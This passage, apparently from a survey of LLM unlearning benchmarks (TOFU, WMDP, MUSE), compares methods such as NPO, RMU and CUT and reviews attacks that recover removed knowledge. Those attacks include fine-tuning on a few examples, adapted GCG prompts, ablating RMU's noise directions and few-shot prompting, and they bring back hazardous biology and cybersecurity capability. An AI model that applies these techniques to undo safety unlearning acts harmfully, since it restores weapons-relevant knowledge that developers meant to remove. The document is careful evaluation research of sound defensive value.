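It scored 0.70 on both halves in the same experiment. The table gives Fan and colleagues' main results for Llama 2, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Forget quality, 5% set | Utility, 5% set | Forget quality, 10% set | Utility, 10% set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
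| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| Gradient ascent | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.00 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.56 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.54 |
| "I don't know" | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.57 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.54 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.62 |

NPO and SimNPO pass the 0.05 threshold on both sets, and every older baseline fails by many orders of magnitude. NPO's score falls from 0.79 to 0.29 on the larger set because the test is stricter with 400 questions than with 200. The gap between the curves is roughly 0.07 in both cases.

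The low score for the "I don't know" baseline suggests that its forgetting was shallow. The model had learned to refuse, but its average truth ratio on the 5% set was 0.55, closer to the target model's 0.49 than to the retrained model's 0.66. The truth ratio can therefore partly substitute for a recovery test, because it can detect that a model still prefers the true answer even when it refuses to give it. Comparing full distributions can also reveal failures that averages miss. On the same set, gradient ascent matched the retrained model's average of 0.66 but still failed the distribution comparison.

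The overall utility score understates how much NPO and SimNPO damaged the model's knowledge of the retained authors, which they were supposed to preserve. On the 5% set, the ROUGE score on retained authors fell from 0.98 to 0.47 with NPO and to 0.54 with SimNPO, while the retrained model scored 0.97. Overall utility fell by only about 0.05, partly because some of the scores for real authors and world facts went up.

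Second, Fan and colleagues searched over several settings for NPO and SimNPO, and trained NPO for up to 20 epochs on the 5% set to find its best version. They ran the older baselines with settings from earlier papers. TOFU has no held-out questions for choosing settings, so such a search can fit a method to the test. The difference between 10⁻⁹ and 0.79 is probably too large for tuning alone to explain, but this is less certain for the difference between 0.79 and 0.99.

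Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) later got different results in *BLADE*, when they ran both methods on a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model using OpenUnlearning, a shared code base that includes TOFU. On the 5% set, SimNPO left the average probability of the forget-set answers at 0.85, compared with 0.13 for the retrained model, so it had removed very little. NPO brought the probability down to 0.25 but lowered utility from about 0.60 to 0.45. Both the model and the settings differed from those of Fan and colleagues, and it isn't clear which difference made SimNPO fail.

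### Combined and rephrased questions

By late 2024, researchers relied heavily on TOFU scores. In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 72 unlearning papers from that year and found that 31% used TOFU or WMDP. They then tested whether high scores stayed high after harmless changes to the questions.

Their main change was to ask about two authors in the same prompt, one from the forget set and one from the retain set. One such prompt asks for the names of a forget-set author born in Astana in 1952 and a retain-set author born in Accra in 1953. The retrained model gives a made-up description of the first author and names the second correctly. The "I don't know" baseline refuses the whole prompt. ECO trains a classifier to recognise forget-set questions and corrupts them before the model processes them, but it does not corrupt this prompt, and the model names both authors.

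ECO's answer is a clear case of recovery, since the knowledge was intact behind the classifier. But it is one example, and Thaker and colleagues measured the other kind of failure. They scored only the answers about retained authors. For both ECO and the "I don't know" baseline, these answers got much worse when a forget-set question was added, usually because the model refused everything. Gradient ascent scored about the same with or without the added question, although its scores were lower to begin with. The experiment didn't include NPO or SimNPO.

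Thaker and colleagues saw a similar effect on WMDP. They took multiple-choice questions that a model should still answer and replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the texts used for unlearning. Overall accuracy fell by 28 points for a model unlearned with WMDP's main baseline, while the original model's accuracy generally rose.

They also showed that a simple filter can score well on a benchmark of this form without changing the model. The filter searches each question and answer for the full name of a forgotten author and, if it finds one, replaces the answer with a refusal. It blocked every question in the 1% and 5% forget sets and 99.7% of those in the 10% set, and left every retained answer unchanged. But it wouldn't pass forget quality, TOFU's own forgetting test, because a fixed refusal gives zero probability to both true and false answers, which leaves the truth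 ratio undefined. The result is a stronger objection to papers that report only accuracy or ROUGE on TOFU than to forget quality.

Rephrasing the questions had less effect. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) unlearned the 10% forget set from Llama 2, then asked its questions in new words. The table gives ROUGE scores on the forget set, and scores closer to the retrained model's are better. DareU is the paper's own method.

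| Model | Original questions | Rephrased questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.908 | 0.522 |
| Retrained | 0.381 | 0.348 |
| Gradient difference | 0.419 | 0.334 |
| "I don't know" | 0.028 | 0.033 |
| NPO | 0.286 | 0.230 |
| DareU | 0.407 | 0.321 |

Rephrasing the questions didn't make any method leak noticeably more, whereas a change of format had exposed a great deal in the Harry Potter model. But rephrasing was a weak attack because it cut the target model's score from 0.908 to 0.522, leaving much less knowledge to draw out. The score gap between a model trained on the authors and one that wasn't shrank from 0.53 to 0.17. Some of the drop in the target model's score may come from correct answers in different words, because ROUGE rewards matching words. A model that has learned each fact from a single question-answer pair may also recall it less reliably when the question changes.

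### Three relearning tests that cannot be ranked

TOFU did not include a relearning test, so researchers proposing new methods designed their own. The tests in the SimNPO, DareU and BLADE papers all fine-tune an unlearned model on material from the forget set.

| Test | Relearning data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SimNPO, by Fan and colleagues | 40 of the 200 pairs in the 5% set, for three epochs | Forget quality falls for SimNPO and NPO, but more slowly for SimNPO |
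| DareU, by Lu and colleagues | The whole 10% set, 400 pairs | ROUGE rises more slowly than for gradient ascent, NPO and "I don't know", but faster than for the retrained model |
| BLADE, by Toufikuzzaman and colleagues | The original forget data | Unlearning degrades |

In the SimNPO paper, Fan and colleagues chose the 40 pairs either at random, repeated five times, or by taking the shortest answers. The shortest answers damaged NPO more than random ones, which fits their claim that NPO neglects short answers, while SimNPO resisted both. Their comparison doesn't include a retrained model given the same extra training. Forget quality would probably fall for that model too, because it would be learning 40 of the answers for the first time. The results therefore show which of the two methods resisted relearning better, but not how much knowledge either had kept.

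**DareU.** Lu and colleagues' method uses a classifier to predict whose data a response draws on, and reinforcement learning to reward the model for responses the classifier doesn't attribute to the forgotten authors. Their relearning test follows one in the WMDP paper and includes a retrained model. They plot each method's gain in ROUGE, so every method starts from zero. This favours DareU, which began relearning with a score of about 0.41, whereas gradient ascent began at 0.00 and the "I don't know" baseline at 0.03. If relearning took all three back to the target model's 0.91, DareU would gain 0.50 and the other two about 0.9, even if the same knowledge remained in each. The retrained model began at 0.38, so it is a fairer comparison. DareU relearned the forget set faster than that model, which suggests that some of the original knowledge remained.

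BLADE, a method from Toufikuzzaman and colleagues, makes the model uncertain about each token of a forgotten answer, stops once the uncertainty passes a threshold, and repairs damage to the retain set before each forgetting step. It was the best method or close to it against rephrased questions, jailbreak prompts and automatically generated strings of text, but it was vulnerable to relearning. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues suggest that their training moves the model just far enough to hide the traces of the forget data, "without an adversarial safety margin".

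This is unsurprising because BLADE trains only the small added weights of LoRA and leaves the original weights unchanged. Switching the added weights off restores the original model, which Toufikuzzaman and colleagues present as an advantage. If a developer published the added and original weights as separate files, an outsider could recover the forgotten authors without any training. BLADE's headline score doesn't measure how easily they can be recovered. It combines utility with low probability and low ROUGE on the forget set, and on the 5% set BLADE gets 0.80 while the retrained model gets 0.68. Since the retrained model was never trained on the forget set, a score that ranks BLADE above it rewards suppression beyond what retraining would produce.

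These tests don't provide a basis for ranking SimNPO, DareU and BLADE by robustness. Relearning on 40 pairs is a much milder attack than relearning on 400, and a p-value and a gain in ROUGE have no common scale. The models also differ. Fan and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, as did Lu and colleagues, while BLADE's TOFU experiments used Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. All three papers include NPO, but it isn't a common baseline because its starting point varied. After unlearning the 10% set, its ROUGE score on retained authors was 0.44 in Fan and colleagues' runs and 0.32 in Lu and colleagues', so "more robust than NPO" refers to a different NPO model in each paper.

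All three tests also train on answers from the forget set. The later BLUR benchmark tries relearning on TOFU with loosely related text instead.

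## WMDP: hazardous knowledge and an appendix on fine-tuning

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) covers real hazardous knowledge that models pick up in pretraining, whereas TOFU uses invented authors. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) provides multiple-choice questions, text to unlearn and its own unlearning method. It also reports three recovery tests, and the main text presents two of them as evidence that the method is robust. In the third, in an appendix, fine-tuning brought the unlearned knowledge back.

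The paper has two versions whose figures should not be mixed. The earlier version has 4,157 questions and a method called CUT (Contrastive Unlearn Tuning). The later version has 3,668 questions and replaces CUT with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). Li and colleagues' results given here all come from the CUT version, while the outside tests of their method used RMU.

### The questions and the text to unlearn

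The CUT version has 1,520 questions on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000. To avoid publishing dangerous instructions, they asked about knowledge that leads up to hazardous work, is closely related to it or is one component of it. Experts then removed any question they considered sensitive.

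To check that these substitutes measure the right thing, Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions they had judged too sensitive to publish. Two open chat models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This supports the substitution, although 122 questions is a small sample. A high score doesn't mean a model could guide someone through an attack, which takes planning as well as facts.

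A model's answer is whichever of the letters A to D it gives the highest probability. A model that has only learned to refuse can still score well, which helps the test distinguish refusal from forgetting. But the score doesn't measure what the model would write if asked the question without the options.

Li and colleagues also provide forget corpora for biology and cybersecurity. The biology corpus consists of the research papers they used to write the questions. For cybersecurity, they searched GitHub by keyword and kept only the passages that a language model rated as highly relevant to attacks. They left chemistry out of the unlearning experiments because they were unsure whether the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability.

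WMDP withholds its test questions during unlearning, whereas TOFU uses the same question-answer pairs as both the forget set and the test. Li and colleagues wanted methods to generalise from limited samples to a whole field. In biology, though, methods only have to generalise from a set of papers to questions about those papers.

The benchmark also includes retain corpora on general biology and general computing, but CUT doesn't use them. Li and colleagues found that CUT worked better with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, because text on related subjects could reteach the model what CUT was removing. Outside researchers later used the biology retain corpus to undo RMU.

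WMDP has no retrained model to compare against, so the target is chance accuracy. That is probably too strict, since someone who knows ordinary biology can rule out some wrong options without any hazardous knowledge.

### The losses behind CUT and RMU

Gradient ascent and NPO make particular answers less likely. CUT works on the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. It begins by building a control vector for each hazardous topic. The original model processes one sentence that describes it as a novice in the topic and another that describes it as an expert, and CUT subtracts the second set of activations from the first:

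h = M_original(novice) − M_original(expert)

Here M stands for the activations at one chosen layer, and h is supposed to point from expertise towards ignorance. During training, CUT picks one of these vectors at random and pushes the activations for a forget-corpus passage x along it:

L_forget = average over forget passages of ‖M_new(x) − (M_original(x) + c · h)‖²

The double bars give the length of a vector, and c sets how far the activations should move. A retain loss holds the activations for ordinary text in place:

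L_retain = average over retain passages of ‖M_new(x) − M_original(x)‖²

CUT minimises L_forget + α · L_retain, where α sets the weight on preservation. It updates only the chosen layer and the two before it.

Suppose that activations have two numbers instead of thousands, and that a hazardous passage produces (3, 1) in the original model. If h is (−0.2, 0.1) and c is 10, the target is (1, 2), and the forget loss starts at 2² + 1² = 5. Training that moves the activations to (1.5, 1.8) cuts it to 0.29. If the same training shifts an ordinary passage's activations from (2, 2) to (2.1, 1.9), the retain loss is 0.02. With α at 100, this adds 2 to the total loss, so even a small change to the activations on ordinary text raises the total substantially.

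RMU keeps the retain loss and changes the target. As Arditi and Chughtai (2024) explain in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, it draws one random direction u before training and pushes all hazardous passages towards the same point:

L_forget = average over forget passages of ‖M_new(x) − c · u‖²

If u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, the target is (6, 8) regardless of the passage's topic. RMU therefore pushes the model's activations toward noise, whereas CUT pushes them toward those of a novice. This difference may matter less in practice, because a CUT model produced gibberish in Li and colleagues' adversarial test, where a real novice would have given a coherent wrong answer.

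### CUT against three earlier methods

Li and colleagues compared CUT with three existing methods on Zephyr-7B. LLMU combines gradient ascent on the forget corpus with training on random responses and on ordinary text. SCRUB trains a copy of the model to disagree with the original on the forget corpus and agree with it elsewhere. SSD finds the weights that matter more for the forget corpus than for the retain corpus and shrinks them. Li and colleagues measured utility with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4 grades. The table gives their main results from the CUT version. Lower is better in the two WMDP columns.

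| Model | MMLU | MT-Bench | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B before unlearning | 58.5 | 7.33 | 65.5 | 42.9 |
| Zephyr-7B with CUT | 57.0 | 7.20 | 29.3 | 24.9 |
| Zephyr-7B with SCRUB | 53.7 | 7.09 | 45.2 | 38.4 |
| Zephyr-7B with SSD | 41.5 | 5.48 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Zephyr-7B with LLMU | 45.2 | 1.00 | 59.5 | 38.2 |
| Yi-34B before unlearning | 72.9 | 7.65 | 76.3 | 45.8 |
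| Yi-34B with CUT | 69.0 | 7.11 | 30.9 | 29.2 |

CUT removed about nine-tenths of Zephyr's biology score above chance and lowered its MMLU score by 1.5 points. No other method came close to that combination. SCRUB's row is unreliable, because the fuller table in the appendix gives it 43.4 on biology, 51.9 on MMLU and only 1.43 on MT-Bench, which is consistent with a nearly unusable model rather than a fluent one. SCRUB and SSD were originally designed for image classifiers, so Li and colleagues had to adapt them. They suggest that SCRUB may have done badly because it needs most of the relevant training data, which nobody can supply for a whole field of knowledge.

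The overall MMLU score also hides damage to related subjects. Zephyr's accuracy in college biology barely changed, but in virology it fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, which is below chance. Yi-34B's accuracy in computer security fell from 84% to 46%. Removing non-hazardous subjects can cause similar damage. When Li and colleagues used CUT to remove two of MMLU's law subjects from Zephyr, its accuracy in jurisprudence, a subject it was supposed to retain, fell from 71.3% to 32.4%.

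### Two robustness tests and Appendix B.5

For the probing test, Li and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict the correct option from the unlearned models' activations. They trained on half of the questions, tested on the rest, and tried every layer. Accuracy was only slightly above chance for both subjects and both model sizes. They concluded that CUT "does not merely mask or hide the information superficially".

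Their adversarial test was much smaller. They took one question from each subject, reworded it so that the original Yi-34B would refuse to answer, and ran GCG, an automated search for a string of text that makes a model comply. The search overcame the original model's refusal in under 50 steps. Against the CUT model, it produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on one processor. Li and colleagues call the experiment qualitative, and two questions are too few to estimate how often such attacks fail. They nevertheless write in the introduction that "unlearned knowledge cannot be recovered by linear probing or adversarial attacks".

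Appendix B.5 reports the relearning attack. Zephyr was hard to fine-tune on plain text because it had been trained as a chat model, so Li and colleagues applied CUT to Mistral-7B, Zephyr's base model. They then fine-tuned it on cybersecurity text until the loss levelled off, and its score on the cybersecurity questions recovered. They state that CUT "is unable to prevent finetuning from recovering performance". They did not repeat the experiment for biology, where the model had more knowledge for CUT to remove.

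The appendix is inconsistent about whether the fine-tuning text was the cybersecurity retain corpus, as its prose states, or the forget set, as the figure caption states. Recovery after fine-tuning on the retain corpus, which covers subjects such as operating systems and web development, would be strong evidence that the hazardous knowledge had survived, whereas the forget set could have taught some of it again. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment in the RMU version as fine-tuning on the entire forget set. Either way, the experiment lacked a control model without the hazardous knowledge, which would have shown how much the fine-tuning taught.

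### The closed-model defence

Li and colleagues defend CUT on the grounds that they designed it for a company that keeps its weights private. In their scenario, a customer may fine-tune a model through the company's interface, and the company then applies unlearning before making the model available. The attacker's fine-tuning comes before the unlearning, so the attack in Appendix B.5 can't happen. They say in the discussion that CUT does not prevent relearning in open models, and in the limitations that malicious users could trivially put the information back.

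This reasonably answers the charge that they concealed the result. It also means the protection depends on the company repeating the unlearning every time a customer fine-tunes the model. If the company unlearns only once and then sells fine-tuning, customers can do what the testers in the appendix did.

The defence works less well for the probing test. An attacker with only a chat window or a fine-tuning interface can't see activations, so can't probe them. Li and colleagues used probing to argue that the knowledge was no longer in the model, and the fine-tuning result is directly relevant to that argument even if the weights stay private. In the introduction, they report that probes failed to find the knowledge, but they don't mention that fine-tuning restored the score.

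### Removing the noise from RMU

Arditi and Chughtai spent a few days examining the RMU version of Zephyr. On hazardous prompts, its activations matched the original model's until about the eighth layer, then suddenly became much larger and very different. They inferred a simple mechanism in which RMU detects a hazardous subject and adds a large vector of "junk" that stops the later layers from working properly.

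Arditi and Chughtai estimated the junk direction for each subject from the average difference between the two models' activations, then stopped the RMU model from writing anything along those directions. This mostly restored coherent text and recovered about 71% of the gap between the two models on WMDP biology and about 45% on cybersecurity. They attributed the remaining gap to a deeper kind of unlearning, perhaps because RMU had repurposed neurons that used to carry the knowledge, but their preliminary checks were inconclusive.

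A WMDP author commented under the note that the paper had focused on the closed-model scenario, and wondered whether RMU should still count as unlearning or as a robust form of refusal. The mechanism at least differs from ordinary refusal. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* reports a clean refusal direction in only one of six models that had unlearned WMDP's biology material.

### Ten examples of general biology

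Łucki and colleagues tested RMU much more thoroughly, using the published Zephyr weights and the 1,273 biology questions in the later version of WMDP. They also trained an NPO model and a DPO model. The DPO model represented ordinary safety training, since it was trained to prefer refusing hazardous questions over answering them correctly. Hazardous knowledge should be harder to recover from the unlearned models than from the DPO model if unlearning removes knowledge that safety training only hides.

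The table gives accuracy on the biology questions. The original model scored 64.4%.

| Test | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Reading answers from intermediate layers | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Adversarial text before the question | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Deleting a small share of the weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-corpus examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
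| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-corpus examples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Removing directions from the activations | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |

Fine-tuning the RMU model on ten examples that exclude the hazardous material raised its accuracy to 61.6%, recovering over 90% of the lost accuracy, while MMLU fell by less than two points. Ten passages can't teach the answers to hundreds of specialist questions, so the knowledge must still have been in the model. With 1,000 retain-corpus examples, all three models recovered fully.

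The last row is even harder to explain as new learning, because the test adds no data and doesn't change the weights. Łucki and colleagues extended Arditi and Chughtai's approach by estimating a separate direction for each layer. A single direction gave 54.2%, about the same recovery as in the original note, while separate directions brought RMU to 64.7%. Arditi and Chughtai had apparently mistaken more of the same noise for deeper unlearning in biology.

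These results also suggest that the failed probes may not show that RMU removed the knowledge. Łucki and colleagues did barely better than chance when they read answers directly from RMU's intermediate layers, in line with the WMDP paper, yet the same model answered normally once they removed the noise. The later layers probably hold many of the facts in their weights and retrieve them only when they receive normal activations. If so, a probe applied to scrambled activations would find nothing even though the weights still contained the knowledge.

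GCG's earlier failure was misleading for a similar reason. Łucki and colleagues warn that noise in the activations disrupts the standard search, so a method that adds noise can appear robust to it. They adapted the search to unlearned models and ran it on six questions. The resulting text raised RMU's accuracy on the whole biology set to 53.9%.

Łucki and colleagues conclude that unlearning, like safety training, mostly obscures knowledge. The table supports this for RMU, since knowledge was easier to restore in the RMU model than in the DPO model in every test except reading from intermediate layers. The NPO model resisted better, and they see signs of deeper unlearning in it. But it also lost more general ability, scoring 52.1 on MMLU compared with 57.1 for RMU and 58.1 for the original, so it may have resisted partly because it is a weaker model.

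A model can score well on multiple-choice questions without being able to help an attacker. Some adversarial text made the RMU model able to converse again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. The text that recovered the highest scores did not always restore normal conversation. The tests show that the weights retained the knowledge, but they are weaker evidence that a restored model could use it well.

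### Open-ended answers and two kinds of fine-tuning

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), a group that includes the lead author of the SimNPO paper, took up this problem in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*. They ran twelve methods on WMDP's biology material, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Besides measuring multiple-choice accuracy, they scored open-ended answers on their agreement with the original model's correct answer.

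Multiple-choice accuracy and open-ended scores often disagreed. NPO and RMU could have the same multiple-choice accuracy but quite different open-ended scores. In one example, both models picked a wrong letter, which counts as successful forgetting, and produced nonsense when they had to write an answer. Methods that teach refusal looked weak on multiple choice because the right letter was still the most probable, but some did much better on open-ended questions.

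The largest discrepancy was in utility. Fan and colleagues repeated the comparison of NPO and RMU on Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model from another developer. The two methods had similar MMLU scores, 72% and 76%, but on GSM8K, a set of school math problems that require written solutions, RMU scored 90% and NPO scored zero. NPO's low WMDP score therefore came from a model that could no longer solve these problems.

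They also distinguished between relearning on forget-set samples and fine-tuning on an unrelated task. The table gives the Qwen models' multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP after each attack, so higher numbers mean more recovery.

| Attack | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 32 |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics problems | 60 | 32 |
| Fine-tuning on comparing pairs of sentences | 70 | 35 |
| Fine-tuning on the sentiment of film reviews | 53 | 36 |
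| Relearning on forget-set samples | 69 | 79 |
| Rounding the weights to 4 bits | 36 | 29 |

Relearning restored both models' scores, RMU's more than NPO's. Unrelated fine-tuning hardly affected RMU's score but restored much of NPO's. For NPO on this model, fine-tuning on comparing pairs of sentences restored just as much as relearning on forget data, which Fan and colleagues describe as the worst case. This may be because NPO had damaged the model's general ability to respond, and almost any useful training repaired it.

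RMU's resistance seems to contradict the finding that fine-tuning on ten retain-corpus examples undid the unlearning, but the two experiments used different models and different fine-tuning text. Łucki and colleagues used the benchmark's own retain corpus, which for biology consists of papers close to the forgotten subject, while Fan and colleagues used tasks unrelated to biology. Fine-tuning may undo RMU only when the text resembles the hazardous material enough to disturb its detector. Anyone who claims that a method survives "unrelated" fine-tuning therefore needs to specify how unrelated the text was.

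Quantization made little difference on WMDP. In the Llama experiments, 4-bit quantization left NPO's accuracy at 28% and lowered RMU's from 27% to 26%. RMU's MMLU score also fell, from 60% to 56%, so the slight extra forgetting probably came from a general loss of ability. Researchers have found that quantization does far more damage to the unlearning of particular texts.

### A stress test with prompts alone

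The standard WMDP score consists of accuracy on the questions and utility, and includes none of these recovery tests. In August 2026, *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) proposed an extension, WMDP++, that also reports the highest accuracy achieved by any of several prompt attacks, and accuracy on 100 safe questions in each subject that are closely related to the hazardous material.

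GPT-5.2 generated the safe questions. A human expert checked those on cybersecurity, but only language models checked those on biology. The original models answered 96% to 100% of the safe questions correctly, so any large fall in accuracy is easy to see. The table gives the biology results for Zephyr-7B. ELM trains a model to imitate the predictions it would make as a novice, and OrthoGrad removes the part of each forgetting step that would interfere with the retain set.

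| Method | Ordinary questions | Best prompt attack | MMLU | Nearby safe questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 65.9 | – | 58.7 | 98 |
| RMU | 31.7 | 36.4 | 57.6 | 47 |
| ELM | 26.6 | 54.1 | 52.8 | 28 |
| NPO | 25.3 | 51.7 | 42.3 | 26 |
| SimNPO | 45.6 | 41.4 | 47.4 | 67 |
| OrthoGrad | 30.7 | 47.4 | 52.7 | 36 |

RMU lost about one point on MMLU and 51 points on the nearby questions. With only 100 questions, a score of 47% could easily be off by ten points, but the loss is far larger than that. The loss is consistent with the drop in virology scores that Li and colleagues reported for CUT, and is a practical reason not to use either method on a model meant for biologists.

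NPO and ELM had the lowest scores on ordinary questions and the highest under attack, so the standard score gave a misleading ranking. The contrast was sharper on Llama 3, where RMU and SimNPO scored 25.0% and 26.1% on ordinary questions but 28.1% and 60.1% under the best attack. However, RMU cut that model's MMLU score from 60.1 to 40.2 and its score on the nearby questions from 100 to 26. The model was so badly damaged that it had little biology knowledge of any kind left for an attack to recover.

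ELM is the clearest case of prompts alone restoring knowledge. In Diamant and colleagues' experiment, putting a few general biology questions and answers before each test question raised the accuracy of the ELM version of Zephyr from 26.6% to 55.8%. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) reports a similar recovery, to 57.3%, when irrelevant filler text was added, while RMU remained robust. Most of the other models in Diamant and colleagues' experiment stayed close to chance when given worked examples. Several scored exactly 24.67%, which suggests that they chose the same letter every time. These scores can't show whether the models had lost the knowledge or only the ability to answer in this format.

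The figures for the best attack depend heavily on how well the testers ran it. For Zephyr, Diamant and colleagues used the same published RMU weights and the same type of adapted GCG attack as Łucki and colleagues, but recovered only 36.4%, compared with 53.9% in the earlier work. SimNPO's best-attack score on Zephyr is lower than its score without an attack, so the column gives a lower bound on what an attacker could recover rather than a true worst case.

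Prompt attacks were also the weaker test in Doshi and Stickland's *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024), which covered LLMU and RMU. According to Łucki and colleagues, its prompts recovered only moderate amounts of knowledge. WMDP++ has no fine-tuning test. RMU resisted WMDP++'s prompts best on both models, but Łucki and colleagues had already undone RMU almost completely by fine-tuning on ten examples from WMDP's retain corpus.

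## MUSE: news, books and the effect of rounding the weights

MUSE (Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation) combines forget sets of real running text, like the novels in Who's Harry Potter, with a retrained model for each set, as in TOFU. Earlier suites had these features only separately. In *MUSE*, Shi, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran eight baselines and found that none achieved all three goals of removing the text, leaving no sign of its removal and keeping the model useful. Three months later, another group rounded the weights of models unlearned with six of those methods, and much of the forgotten material came back in every model that was still usable after unlearning.

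### News articles and novels

The news corpus consists of BBC articles from after August 2023. Shi and colleagues split them at random into a forget set of 0.8 million tokens, a retain set of 1.6 million and a holdout set of 2 million that no model trains on. They started from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which Meta released before the articles appeared. For the books corpus, the forget set is 1.1 million tokens of the Harry Potter novels, the retain set is 0.5 million tokens from a fan wiki, and the holdout set is more text from the novels. For this corpus they started from ICLM-7B, whose pretraining data did not include the novels.

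Shi and colleagues fine-tuned a target model and a retrained model on each corpus, for five epochs each. Who's Harry Potter left open how much a model should forget about Harry Potter. In MUSE, the fan wiki makes it clear that the model must forget only the novels, so it should still know a good deal about Hogwarts after unlearning.

GPT-4 wrote questions from excerpts of both corpora, and each answer is a short phrase copied from the excerpt. One asks what position the MP Stuart McDonald has taken up (the answer is "The SNP's new treasurer"). MUSE also has a second retain set for training, so unlearning methods can't preserve their utility score by training on the text that the test questions come from.

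### Six criteria

Three of the criteria reflect what the data owner would want: no verbatim memorization, no knowledge memorization and no privacy leakage. The other three, which matter to the developer, are utility, scalability to large forget sets, and sustainability, which means coping with successive removal requests.

The two memorization scores use ROUGE-L, the measure of shared wording that TOFU also uses, but in a version that penalises surplus words as well as missing ones:

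verbatim memorization = average over forget passages of ROUGE(model's continuation, real continuation)

knowledge memorization = average over forget questions of ROUGE(model's answer, correct answer)

In the verbatim memorization test, the model continues a passage from its opening, generating up to 128 tokens by default in Shi and colleagues' published code. Utility is the knowledge score on questions about the retain set.

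Privacy leakage measures whether an outsider could tell that the forget set had been in the training data. If a hospital removes a patient's record from a diagnostic model, for example, evidence that the record was once there could still link the patient to the disease. MUSE uses a membership inference test called Min-K% Prob, which averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens in a passage (the bottom 40% by default). The average is higher when the model has trained on the passage, because few of the tokens are then very unlikely.

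The benchmark then compares forget passages with held-out ones. Suppose we pick one of each at random. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that the held-out passage gets the higher average. It is near 0 for the target model, because text from the training data almost always wins, and near 0.5 for a model that treats the two kinds alike. On the news corpus the retrained model's AUC is 0.47. The score is the relative difference from that model:

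privacy leakage = 100 × (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model

An unlearned model with an AUC of 0.25 would score −47, which means the forget set still looks like training data. Shi and colleagues call this under-unlearning. An AUC of 0.98 would score +109, which is over-unlearning. This also leaks information, because if the model assigns a text a much lower probability than similar articles, somebody probably removed it. Shi and colleagues accept scores between −5 and 5.

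### The eight baselines and task vectors

Gradient ascent and NPO each appear in three versions: alone, with ordinary training on retain text, and with the KL penalty that TOFU's third baseline uses. The seventh baseline adapts Who's Harry Potter. As the target model generates text, this baseline lowers the probabilities of tokens that a reinforced model makes more likely, without using the original method's dictionary or fine-tuning.

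The eighth baseline, task vectors, works by arithmetic on the weights. The developer trains the target model further on the forget set until it overfits, records how each weight moved, and moves the target's weights the opposite way:

w_unlearned = w_target − α · (w_reinforced − w_target)

If the extra training raises a weight from 0.412 to 0.415, the task vector's entry for that weight is 0.003, and with α at 1 the unlearned weight is 0.409. The method assumes that moving the weights in the opposite direction from further training on a text makes the model forget that text.

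### Zero is the wrong target

The table gives the results of Shi and colleagues on the news corpus.

| Model | Verbatim | Knowledge | Privacy leakage | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 27.4 | 50.2 | −96.1 | 44.8 |
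| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.4 | 0.0 |
| NPO + retain training | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |
| NPO + KL | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8 | 45.4 |
| Task vectors | 57.2 | 66.2 | −99.8 | 55.8 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 19.7 | 21.2 | 109.6 | 28.3 |

Gradient ascent scores 0 on both of MUSE's memorization measures, where lower is better, but it also scores 0 on utility. After a single epoch, the model can no longer answer questions about any news article.

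The retrained model scores 20.8 and 33.1 without having seen the forget set, because news stories share phrases and facts, and some words in a continuation will match by luck. A model that scores far below these values has lost something that retraining would have kept, such as the ability to continue a news report plausibly, so it has failed by MUSE's definition of unlearning. The memorization scores don't penalise this. Only utility and privacy leakage can, and gradient ascent almost passes on privacy with 5.2, probably because a broken model predicts forgotten and held-out text equally badly. A later rerun of the same method gave 40.4.

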